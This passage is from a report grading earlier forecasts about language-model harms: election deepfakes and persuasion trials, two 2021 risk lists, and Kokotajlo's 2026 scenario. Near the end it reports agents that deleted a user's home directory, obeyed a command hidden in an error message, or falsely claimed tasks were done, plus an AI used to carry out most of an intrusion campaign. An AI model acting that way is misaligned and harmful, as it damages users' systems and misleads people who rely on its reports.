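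Few dispute that language models made writing cheaper, but the saving mattered less than it might seem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, covers every case in a database of AI use in the 2024 elections compiled by the magazine WIRED. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars, a trivial saving for a government or a campaign.

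### The elections of 2024

As many as two billion people were due to vote in 2024. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that Meta had removed around 20 new covert influence operations that year. *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (Axios, 2024) reported that AI-generated content on politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that Meta's fact-checking partners rated during the main election periods.

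Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 cases of AI-generated content that spread widely during the British general election, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), and 11 during the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to Europarabct. They found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes in the US presidential race, according to a passage quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

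Simpler fakes were much more common than AI-generated ones. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project count in which edited or mislabelled media outnumbered AI-generated content by seven to one in the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact for *Not the AI election* that the two biggest false stories in the closing weeks of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and the government's response to hurricanes, did not depend on AI.

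These counts have a serious gap because most of the cases are images, video or audio, where a fake can be exposed, while the forecasts concerned text. Fact-checkers who rate a false post usually don't know whether a person or a machine wrote it, so Meta's 1% probably omits much machine-written text. Still, enough machine-written text to match the boldest forecasts should have raised total covert activity, regardless of who or what wrote it, and Meta described the volumes as low. This report therefore rates the claim about volume "partly right" and classes its failure as one of size.

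The Turing Institute found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any election in 2024. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, gave Parliament two reasons. There was little such material compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed it mostly agreed with it already. These reasons make a large effect unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected, and a few thousand votes can decide a close race.

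Stockwell did find other harms. Some voters no longer knew whether genuine election material was real. People made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, several of whom described their distress. One British candidate received abuse after his profile picture, which looked edited, led to a rumour that he was an AI invention. Goldstein's team had foreseen something like this last case, warning that people who were told any account could be a bot might dismiss their opponents as fake, so that warnings about disinformation would themselves spread distrust.

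### Open use in 2026

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican party. The multiple implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024, and that small base is the main reason the multiple is so large.

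Many of these ads were harmless and used AI in place of stock footage. Others were deepfakes, including one that showed a candidate for the Senate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, according to a Fortune report that month. More than 70% of the videos did not disclose their use of AI.

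This was largely different from what the studies had forecast. The money paid for advertising by domestic political groups, while CSET had concentrated on foreign governments and hidden campaigns. The ads were also mostly video. Goldstein's team deserves some credit for expecting a wider range of actors. The amount spent doesn't show how many votes the ads changed, and there is no good estimate yet of their effect on the 2026 results.

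### Persuasion in trials

If disinformation campaigns had changed little by 2024, one possible explanation was that generated text didn't persuade readers. Early results were mixed. Kreps, McCain and Brundage, whose tests of GPT-2's credibility had helped OpenAI decide on its release, also tested whether the stories they showed readers changed attitudes on immigration. No set of stories did, according to APSA's *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*.

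Goldstein and other colleagues then compared GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six English-language articles from covert foreign campaigns and had GPT-3 write articles on the same subjects. GPT-3's articles were nearly as compelling as the originals (Stanford HAI, 2024). In the version published in *PNAS Nexus* (2024), about 24% of people who had read no article agreed with the propagandist's main claim, compared with about 47% of those who had read the real propaganda and 44% of those who had read GPT-3's version. Editing the prompts and discarding weak articles closed the remaining gap.

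Respondents to a quiz in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023) also could not reliably tell GPT-3's tweets from real ones. The study analysed 697 responses, and the tweets covered subjects such as vaccines and climate change.

Conversation turned out to be more persuasive than articles, as Goldstein's team had suspected it might. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest test in *Science* in December 2025. Almost 77,000 British adults talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. On average the models moved people by about 9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods moved them by about 16. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use particular strategies raised it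 by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual helped much less. The models persuaded people mainly by filling their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Opinions of candidates were harder to shift than opinions on issues. In a *Nature* paper published the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for a candidate in three national elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

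Language models can be less persuasive when people suspect them of bias. In an experiment from December 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with a version of ChatGPT that argued for the consensus among academic economists. It persuaded people in both parties, but less so if they had first read a message describing it as biased against their side.

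The claim that machine-written text would persuade people was right, as was CSET's description of its own results as a low-end estimate. Both groups' emphasis on tailored messages has held up less well.

### From a trial to an electorate

Researchers pay trial participants to read messages or talk to a chatbot, but most voters would close a propagandist's chatbot if nobody paid them to use it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. In their survey experiments, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a real campaign advertisement once people saw it. When they simulated a campaign that also had to pay for attention, persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with about $100 by normal methods. The saving is useful but not revolutionary,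 and ordinary advertising was far easier to expand.

If a chatbot moves everyone who talks to it by 9 points, and one voter in a hundred talks to it, average opinion moves by 0.09 points. Some of that shift fades (in one part of Hackenburg's study, about two-fifths of the effect remained after a month), and the other side can use chatbots too. A chatbot that has a large effect in a trial may therefore have no visible effect on an election.

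Olejnik (2026), however, argues in *Weaponising AI*, a commentary for King's College London, that AI persuasion is already affecting electoral politics because models can produce unlimited authoritative-sounding information. The trials partly support this argument, since dense information was what persuaded people. But the trials had a guaranteed audience, which propagandists find hard to get. That difficulty would matter less if voters came to rely on a chatbot for political information and somebody slanted its answers. Goldstein's team raised the possibility of manipulating ordinary chatbots in this way, and by November 2025 the Turing Institute was treating it as an election threat in Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*.

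### Supply, demand and reputation

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the most systematic case against the alarm in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2023, before most of the evidence existed. They addressed three common fears. The first was that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation. They replied that the internet already held far more than anyone read, and that most people see little of it, while a small minority who seek it out consume most of it. The second was that AI would improve the quality of misinformation. They argued that propagandists could already make convincing fakes but seldom did, because their audience did not demand them. The third was that AI would personalise misinformation. They answered that a propagandist still needs data on each target and a way to reach them, and that there was little evidence that personalised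 political messages work much better than a good general one.

Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that AI makes false stories cheaper to produce but not to spread, and that extra stories compete for the same readers. They also argue that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it and are less inclined to check it. They add that the argument may apply best to close, polarised races, where both parties already reach most voters.

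The events of 2024 fit this account well, and Simon, Altay and Mercier deserve credit for a forecast that went against most commentary at the time. Goldstein's team had also made it a main conclusion that measures against the supply of misinformation are only partial solutions while demand for it remains. But their table of predicted changes, the part that could be turned into a warning, is almost entirely about supply.

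*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of how influencers, political consultants and others use AI, offers a different explanation. The creators in the study tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. On this view, cost, quality and distribution matter less than the consequences people expect. If demand is the limit, better tools should change little, but if reputation is the limit, use can jump as soon as the risk seems to fall. The rise in spending on AI advertisements between 2024 and 2026 looks more like the second pattern, although video tools also improved greatly over that period, which could explain much of the rise.

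Counts of covert campaigns also miss the ones that nobody caught. In Al Jazeera's *Meta says AI had only 'modest' impact on global elections in 2024* (2024), Clegg doubted that AI was "a particularly effective tool" for evading Meta's defences, but he could speak only for the networks that Meta had found. Public records of AI incidents have a similar weakness. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues analysed 499 of them in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) and warned that harms which build up slowly rarely appear, because each entry must be a single event. Stockwell explains in *Lessons Learned* (2025) that the Turing Institute has asked for laws giving researchers access to platforms' data on disinformation campaigns, without which nobody outside the companies can check their figures.

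### Whether the warnings prevented the harm

Companies took precautions in 2024. In the month before the US election, Meta blocked 590,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of the leading candidates and President Biden, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation*. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering some election questions. OpenAI, whose staff had helped to write the 2023 report, banned the accounts it linked to influence operations. Years of warnings plausibly contributed to these precautions.

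It is less clear that the harm would have occurred without these precautions. The refused requests are weak evidence that it would have, because many people want a picture of a politician for a joke, and half the cases in Kapoor and Narayanan's review were not deceptive. Models without safeguards provide a better test. From 2023, anyone could download capable language models, starting with Meta's LLaMA, and run them without supervision. News outlets predicted a flood of misinformation, but Kapoor and Narayanan found no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion using LLaMA or any other language model. People whose requests were refused could also have made fakes without AI, as many people did.

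Punishment may have done more to prevent AI propaganda. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reports that the recording took 20 minutes to make and cost $1. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated such calls on that scale during the campaign. But the rules against them were years old and applied to any recording, so any deterrent effect owes little to forecasts about AI. This evidence is too weak to credit the warnings with preventing a flood of propaganda, and the verdicts on volume and election results stand.

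## Two lists of harms from 2021: "Stochastic Parrots" and DeepMind's taxonomy

In 2021, researchers published two long lists of harms that included disinformation. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big and described harms they thought developers were neglecting. Later that year DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which lists 21 risks.

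### How the authors made the lists

"Stochastic Parrots" reviews existing research and reports no new experiments. Its four authors included Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team when it was written. Bender told UW News in March 2021 that it was the first exhaustive review of the literature on these risks. The paper was famous by then. Google had asked Gebru to withdraw it or remove her name, and she left the company in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

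"Stochastic Parrots" makes four main arguments. Training large models uses a great deal of energy, while the people climate change hurts first, such as residents of the Maldives, rarely have large models in their own languages. The training data come from the internet, which overrepresents young people and rich countries, and there is too much of it to document properly. Readers assume that whatever produced a fluent text understands it. The race to build bigger models draws researchers away from other approaches that might lead to real language understanding.

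Twenty-three authors compiled DeepMind's list between autumn 2020 and summer 2021. They drew the risks from research in fields such as linguistics, AI safety and gender studies, from news reports and civil society groups, and from their own experience. They sorted them into six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like conversation, and effects on jobs, access and the environment. A shorter version appeared at a conference in 2022.

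Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". Observed risks were well documented and already needed a remedy. Anticipated risks still needed research into how likely they were and in what circumstances they would matter. The team excluded the benefits of language models, harms that arise during training, models that combine text with images or other media, and risks that depended on abilities they thought were several years away.

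Neither list gives probabilities or dates, and most entries say that something "may" or "could" happen. Both lists were meant to prompt companies to act, so it is fair to read each entry as a forecast that the harm would become a practical problem within a few years.

### Energy, carbon and training data

"Stochastic Parrots" took its most striking energy figure from an earlier study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, which estimated that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year.

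That estimate was much too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that the search emitted about 3 tonnes, largely because it tested small trial models instead of full-sized ones. But they also estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, so a large language model had already exceeded the mistaken figure by the time Bender and Gebru's paper appeared.

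Later models needed far more. The French company Mistral reported in 2025 that its model Large 2 had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions by January of that year. This total includes use and the manufacture of hardware, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure for GPT-3. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected their use to more than double by 2030. Much of this electricity still goes to ordinary computing, but the agency named AI as the main cause of the expected growth.

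Bender and colleagues also suggested that using a model might in the long run take much more energy than training it. Weidinger and colleagues expected the same, citing industry estimates that use accounted for 80–90% of the demand for machine learning computation. In 2025, Google measured the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day would use 0.24 gigawatt-hours daily. Training GPT-3 took about 1.3 gigawatt-hours, so the service would use more energy than that in less than six days. Newer models take much more energy to train, but people also use them for far longer tasks than a single prompt.

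One person's prompts add very little to their emissions. Google put the emissions from the median prompt at 0.03 grams, so somebody who sent 20 prompts a day for a year would cause about 220 grams, compared with the 5 tonnes from everything else. Google reduced its figure to account for the clean electricity it buys, and a more conservative method would give a higher number. Even so, the environmental problem comes much more from the total demand for computing, and how power companies meet it, than from any individual's use.

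The forecast that energy use would become a serious problem was right. DeepMind also warned correctly that greater efficiency might not reduce total energy use. Google said that the energy needed for its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, yet its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. The forecast about carbon was only partly right, because emissions did not rise as steadily as electricity use. Google reported that its data centres' energy emissions fell by 12% in 2024, counting its purchases of clean power. The claim that poor communities would bear most of the damage can't be scored, because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular model.

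The warning about undocumented training data was also right, and companies have since become more secretive. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades AI companies on what they disclose. The average grade fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Bender and colleagues were worried mainly about prejudice in the data, and there was already evidence of it in 2021. In one test, GPT-3 linked the word "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. Disputes over permission to use the data have since caused at least as much public conflict. In Li and colleagues' review of 499 incidents, poor or biased training data contributed to 25 cases, while the way developers collected and used data contributed to 86. These counts probably understate prejudice, because job applicants rejected by a biased system may never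 find out why.

### Form, meaning and the limits of language models

The paper's title comes from its argument that language models don't understand language. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. Bender and colleagues argued that a model is trained only on the forms, so it can learn how words combine but not what they mean. They described a language model as a system that stitches forms together "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by probability. In their view, the text seems meaningful because readers automatically imagine a writer with knowledge and intentions.

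"Stochastic Parrots" did not name a task that language models would never be able to do. It said that models succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", which excludes very little if those tasks include everything people can do in writing. But the paper doubted that bigger models and higher test scores were bringing researchers any closer to general language understanding, and it described models as cheating their way through tests of it. A reader could reasonably conclude that the approach would soon stall. That conclusion was wrong as a forecast about ability, since language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

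DeepMind's taxonomy was more explicit in stating that the lack of any link between words and the physical world "arguably presents a theoretical bound" on what language models can achieve. It also said that making models bigger would not fully stop them from producing false statements. The second claim was right. Models still invent facts, and developers have reduced the problem partly by means other than scale, such as letting models search the web.

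People still argue about what the parrot claim meant. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* says the claim has been refuted under some interpretations but is still valid under others, and attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear definition. One interpretation that is still valid is that understanding requires an intention to communicate something to somebody. This can't be scored as a forecast, because it is a claim about what the word "understanding" means and no test score could refute it.

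The premise has also become less accurate. Developers now train many models on images as well as text, and reward them when their code runs or their answers are correct. Critics of the parrot claim can argue this training gives the models some contact with what words refer to. Defenders can reply that images and rewards still don't amount to an intention to communicate.

Bender has not softened her position. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and she calls language models "synthetic media generating machines". Her argument is about names and marketing, so evidence of what the models can do doesn't settle it.

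The forecast about readers has held up much better than the one about ability. For its 2023 event *Stochastic Parrots Day*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, listed Google engineer Blake Lemoine's claim that a chatbot was sentient among the harms that had already happened. Lemoine knew how such systems were built, and if he could see a person in the text, it's not surprising that many ordinary users did too.

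Bender and colleagues feared that research effort would concentrate on large language models. Researchers and investors did concentrate on them, but nobody knows what the alternatives would have achieved with the same money, so this concern can only be partly scored.

### Verdicts on the anticipated risks

DeepMind's "anticipated" entries are the closest to forecasts in either list. The table leaves out disinformation, which this report has already covered using evidence from recent elections. Some of the table's evidence comes from *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI harms.

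| Forecast | What had happened by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More effective scams and impersonation | Criminals used cloned voices and faces; nobody can count machine-written scam messages | Not scorable for text |
| Manipulation tuned to a simulation of the target | Models were persuasive in trials, but tailoring added little | Partly right (size) |
| Malicious computer code | Attackers used models to write code and to carry out intrusions | Right |
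| Surveillance and censorship | Evidence of both emerged from China, but not of their extent | Right |
| Over-reliance on human-like systems | People acted on false answers and became attached to chatbots | Right |
| Chatbots drawing out private information | Users confided freely, with little sign that chatbots steered them into it | Partly right (actor) |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | Complaints about AI at work increased; no measure isolates the effect | Not scorable |
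| Damage to creative work | Some freelancers lost income; the wider effect is unclear | Partly right (size) |

The verdict on surveillance rests on a few cases, because governments don't publish figures on their use of language models for it. Weidinger and colleagues reasoned that a model can learn to recognise a type of text from a handful of examples, and that a classifier which finds hate speech could also find political dissent. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned users who asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users said the tool looked for calls to protest about human rights in China and passed reports to the Chinese authorities. A month later, the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset with 133,000 examples of text for a language model to check for sensitive content.

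DeepMind's forecast about malicious code was right but too modest. The authors expected coding assistants to produce simple working programs with less and less human help, and thought criminals could use them to write malware. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Claude did 80–90% of the work, including finding weaknesses and stealing passwords, and mostly used existing security tools instead of new malware. The authors had foreseen AI that could help an attacker write a program, but had not described AI that could carry out most of an attack.

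### Over-reliance and attachment

Weidinger and colleagues wrote that people who talk to a fluent program tend to credit it with other human qualities, such as empathy or a stable identity, even when they know it is a machine. They may then over-rely on it, by trusting its advice too much or turning to it for help that it can't safely give. The paper gives the example of an anxious user who asks a chatbot for therapy, and a chatbot that falsely claims to be a qualified therapist.

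This was a real forecast in 2021, because few chatbots then used large language models and there was little research on how people behaved with powerful ones. The authors also argued that a model which is right 99% of the time could be more dangerous than one that is right half the time. Suppose a model is correct with probability *a*, and users act on a share *r* of its answers without checking. Then:

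Errors acted on, per answer = (1 − *a*) × *r*

If people trust the better model and act on 90% of its answers, 0.9% of all its answers lead to a mistake. If they distrust the worse model and act on only 1% of its answers, the share is 0.5%. These values of *r* are invented, and the better model has the higher share only if trust grows faster than errors shrink. People will also use the better model much more often, which adds to the number of mistakes.

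Lawyers have provided the clearest examples. Li and colleagues found a group of incidents in which false information from a model harmed people's legal rights, and in all but one of them somebody had presented the information to a court. A Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce said she had not realised that ChatGPT could make things up. DeepMind's example of false legal advice involved a member of the public who wrongly believed that a drug or weapon was legal, but the people who relied on false information in court included professionals responsible for checking it.

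Users' emotional attachment to chatbots turned out to matter more than the forecast suggested. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week. This estimate is very rough because it came from OpenAI's own classifiers, which look for rare signs in conversations and will sometimes be wrong.

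Many people also grieved when a company changed or withdrew a chatbot they had grown used to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Rowe and colleagues found bursts of posts about such grief. Weidinger and colleagues had mentioned companionship programs and warned that users might be disappointed by a model unsuitable for what they wanted, but had not considered that users might be upset at losing one that suited them very well.

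They also made a related forecast about private information. They thought a chatbot might steer a conversation towards topics that led people to reveal more about themselves. Rowe and colleagues found about 74,000 posts on AI and privacy, including one from a person who had discussed intrusive thoughts with a chatbot, deleted the account and was still terrified that the conversations would leak. This person had wanted someone to talk to, and nothing in the post suggests that the chatbot had to steer them towards the topic.

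### Creative work

DeepMind forecast that language models could reduce artists' sales without breaching copyright. A model could produce a story or song different enough from an existing one to be legal, yet similar enough to replace it. DeepMind compared this to drug companies designing a new compound to get around a rival's patent, and noted that the public can benefit when they do.

In June 2025 an American judge, Vince Chhabria, made nearly the same argument in a case that 13 authors had brought against Meta. He wrote that a model could harm writers by flooding the market with competing works, even if it copied none of their sentences. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that this was happening to them. The biggest payment to authors came three months later, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle another case, but it was for downloading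 pirated books, not for the competition that DeepMind had foreseen.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, found some evidence of lost income among freelancers on the website Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most exposed occupations, such as writing and editing, got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less a month, relative to other freelancers. This is good evidence for one group over a short period. The 5% is not a reliable estimate for creative work in general, because commercial copywriting is easier to replace than a novel by a well-known author.

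The surge in new e-books on Amazon means more competition, but titles that nobody buys don't take sales from other books. The forecast is partly right because the damage has begun, but the extent of the damage outside a few online markets is still unknown.

### Harms the lists missed

A list of risks can also fail by leaving something out. Li and colleagues provide one test of this. Two of the researchers read the incident reports and classified who was harmed and how. They identified 41 kinds of harm, and only one was missing from the earlier research they had consulted. They named it "overburdening ecosystems". For example, several magazines had stopped taking submissions online because machine-written stories overwhelmed their editors.

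This result makes the early lists look better than they were. The researchers began with categories from previous work, including a 2023 list by Weidinger and other colleagues, so most of the incidents fit a category they already had. Unlike the 2021 list, the 2023 list also covered images, audio and video, and in 280 of the 499 incidents the system at fault had produced something other than text alone. Malicious use was the most common cause of incidents involving images, audio or video, and many of these incidents were fake pornography or impersonation. Invented facts were a prominent cause of incidents involving text.

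DeepMind had good reasons to limit its taxonomy to language models, and it said plainly that other kinds of model needed a separate assessment. Still, a government that used the list to prepare for AI in general would have missed fake pornography, which was already common in 2021. Europol's 2022 report on deepfakes would have been more useful.

The list also gave little idea of who would be harmed. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake image or an editor with a full inbox. An earlier study of AI incidents of all kinds had found the opposite. Whether the people harmed are users affects which precautions are worth taking, because warnings on a chatbot's screen can't protect people who never see them.

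Rowe and colleagues, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, used a method that was less likely to reproduce the categories of earlier lists. They had a language model go through 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026, pick out the 575,000 that seemed to be about AI harms, and group them without using any existing list. The resulting categories included most of the risks in a large expert list from MIT. They also included several that the MIT list lacked, including grief over discontinued AI companions and the extra work that falls on staff when an employer adopts AI too early.

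The most important gap in the 2021 lists concerns AI agents, programs that take actions on a computer by themselves. Complaints about them rose steeply in early 2026. One agent deleted a user's entire home directory while the user was away. A coding agent, trying to fix an installation error, ran a command that a hacker had hidden in the error message, which gave the hacker access to the computer. Other users described agents that reported success when they had done nothing. One agent repeatedly told its user that a system was fully set up, although it had never created the part that was supposed to do the work.

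None of these people was trying to cause harm with the agent, so the incidents don't fit DeepMind's category of malicious use. They also involve more than false information, because the program itself did the damage. Weidinger and colleagues had seen an early coding assistant, but they were thinking about criminals who might use it. Excluding more distant abilities kept their list manageable, but it also left out accidents with agents, which became a common complaint within five years.

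The Reddit study can't establish how common these harms are. The researchers chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male and American than the general population. In a check of 50 posts that the model had selected, only about 70% were about AI harms, so well over 100,000 of the 575,000 selected posts may be irrelevant. The researchers chose to include too many posts at that stage rather than miss new problems. More people were also using agents in 2026, so complaints would have risen even if agents had not become more dangerous.

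### Which risk to prepare for first

"Stochastic Parrots" and DeepMind's taxonomy both named most of the harms that language models went on to cause through text. That is a real achievement, but completeness is a weak test of a forecast, because the safest way to avoid omissions is to list everything. A long, unranked list also doesn't show people who have to prepare for the harms which ones to prioritize. A regulator who divided a budget equally among DeepMind's 21 risks would spend less than 5% on each.

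To choose between precautions, a regulator needs four quantities. Let *p* be the probability of a harm, *h* its size if it happens, *e* the share of it that a precaution would remove, and *c* the cost of the precaution. Then:

Harm prevented per unit of cost = *p* × *h* × *e* / *c*

DeepMind's list gives no probabilities for the harms or costs for the precautions, so it can't be used on its own to decide which precautions to take first. Suppose one harm has an 80% chance of happening and a size of 10, and a precaution would reduce it by a tenth. Another has a 10% chance and a size of 50, and an equally expensive precaution would halve it. The first precaution would prevent 0.8 units of expected harm, and the second would prevent 2.5. If the second harm had only a 2% chance, its precaution would prevent 0.5 units, and the first precaution would be the better choice. DeepMind discussed ways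 to reduce the risks, such as removing private data before training, but did not estimate how well they would work.

The "observed" and "anticipated" labels were the only indication of which risks to address first. They described the evidence available in 2021 and were a poor guide to priorities. The risk that a chatbot with a woman's name would reinforce stereotypes about female assistants was "observed" and so already needed a remedy, while fraud and malicious code were "anticipated" and needed further analysis. A company that followed the labels would have dealt with fraud and malicious code last. Yet malicious use was by a wide margin the most common cause of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, with 198 cases. The true gap is probably smaller, because databases of this kind over-represent dramatic stories and most of the 198 cases didn't involve text.

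Weidinger and colleagues called their list a starting point and asked for better ways to measure risk. Even a rough probability for each entry would have made the list more useful and easier to check. Without one, a forecast such as "illegitimate surveillance and censorship" counts as right after a handful of confirmed cases, whether they had thought it almost certain or very unlikely.

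## A year-by-year scenario: "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *What 2026 looks like*. Unlike the two lists of harms, this forecast attached a year to almost every claim. It is a scenario, a connected story of how events might unfold from 2022 to 2026, and Kokotajlo did not expect every detail to come true. He published it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

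### Writing forwards

Starting from the present, Kokotajlo wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, then took it as given and wrote 2023, and so on for each later year. He argued that most authors start with an ending and build the story to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future and aren't arranged to prove a point.

The essay grew out of an online workshop Kokotajlo organised in June 2021 with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small AI forecasting think tank. In AI Impacts' *Vignettes workshop*, the organisers told participants they did not need realistic views about the future. In an interview, Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), Kokotajlo recalled that some people wrote dated timelines, as he did, while many others described a day in the life of an invented character. He guessed that he then spent half his time for two months turning his draft into the essay.

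Kokotajlo regards scenarios as a complement to forecasts with probabilities. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that working through the details can show that an idea is more plausible than it seemed, or that its plot has holes nobody can fix. Two people who write dated stories can also find the year in which they start to disagree, which is hard to do if they only argue about whether progress will be "fast" or "slow". Writing a scenario also raises new questions, such as what the chatbots in Kokotajlo's story would answer when users asked about their feelings.

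The drawback is that a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a story makes *n* claims, and each has probability *p* of being true given that all the earlier ones were, then:

Probability that the whole story is true = *p*ⁿ

If 35 independent claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 2.5%. Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge quickly from his story. He challenged anyone who later held this against him to show a scenario they had written in 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate.

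A story written by always choosing the most plausible next year will also tend to contain fewer surprises than history does. Something surprising happens in most years, but no particular surprise is ever the most plausible event.

### From chatbots to a divided internet

In the story's 2022, the big technology companies have models as large as GPT-3 that also handle images, and have turned some into chatbots. The chatbots are erratic, and intellectuals find them shallow, but people pay for them because they are fun. Programmers start to build what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", in which several copies of a model divide up a task and check one another's work.

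In the scenario, "the hype is insane" by 2023. The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and companies earn that back within a year or so. In 2024 nobody trains a much bigger model, and the excitement fades. The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs, while new factories begin to relieve a chip shortage. Some systems write notes to themselves before they answer, though they often lapse into gibberish. Governments and political campaigns use AI to find out which messages change people's minds, and then produce more of them.

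In the scenario's 2025, developers gain more from running models for longer and in cleverer bureaucracies than from making them bigger. AI learns to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Safety researchers invent situations in which an AI could benefit from treachery, and get results that people can use to support almost any conclusion.

In the scenario's 2026, AI assistants finally work. They shop, help with cover letters and play video games with their users. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, and many treat them as friends. World economic growth has not sped up. The internet has split into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Conservative Christians have their own email program, social network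 and payment system. In the Western left's territory, chatbots complain that some things are painful for them and that the system is rigged.

### Spicer's grades for 2022 to 2024

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that "He got it all right", then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in late 2022, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected never came. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he was helping Kokotajlo publicise a later scenario, "AI 2027".

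Jonny Spicer made a more careful count in 2025. Spicer picked 35 predictions from the story's first three years and scored each for correctness and difficulty, using the rubric Arb had devised for science fiction writers.

| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Sum of the years | Total as Spicer printed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| Partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
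| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 | 35 |

The printed totals are wrong, since 19, 8 and 6 add up to 33. Spicer also reported a mean correctness of 1.43 out of 2, but the yearly figures give (19 × 2 + 9) / 35, or 1.34. Spicer changed several marks after showing them to another forecaster, Eli Lifland, and may not have updated every figure. By either set of figures, a little over half of the claims were right and about a fifth were wrong.

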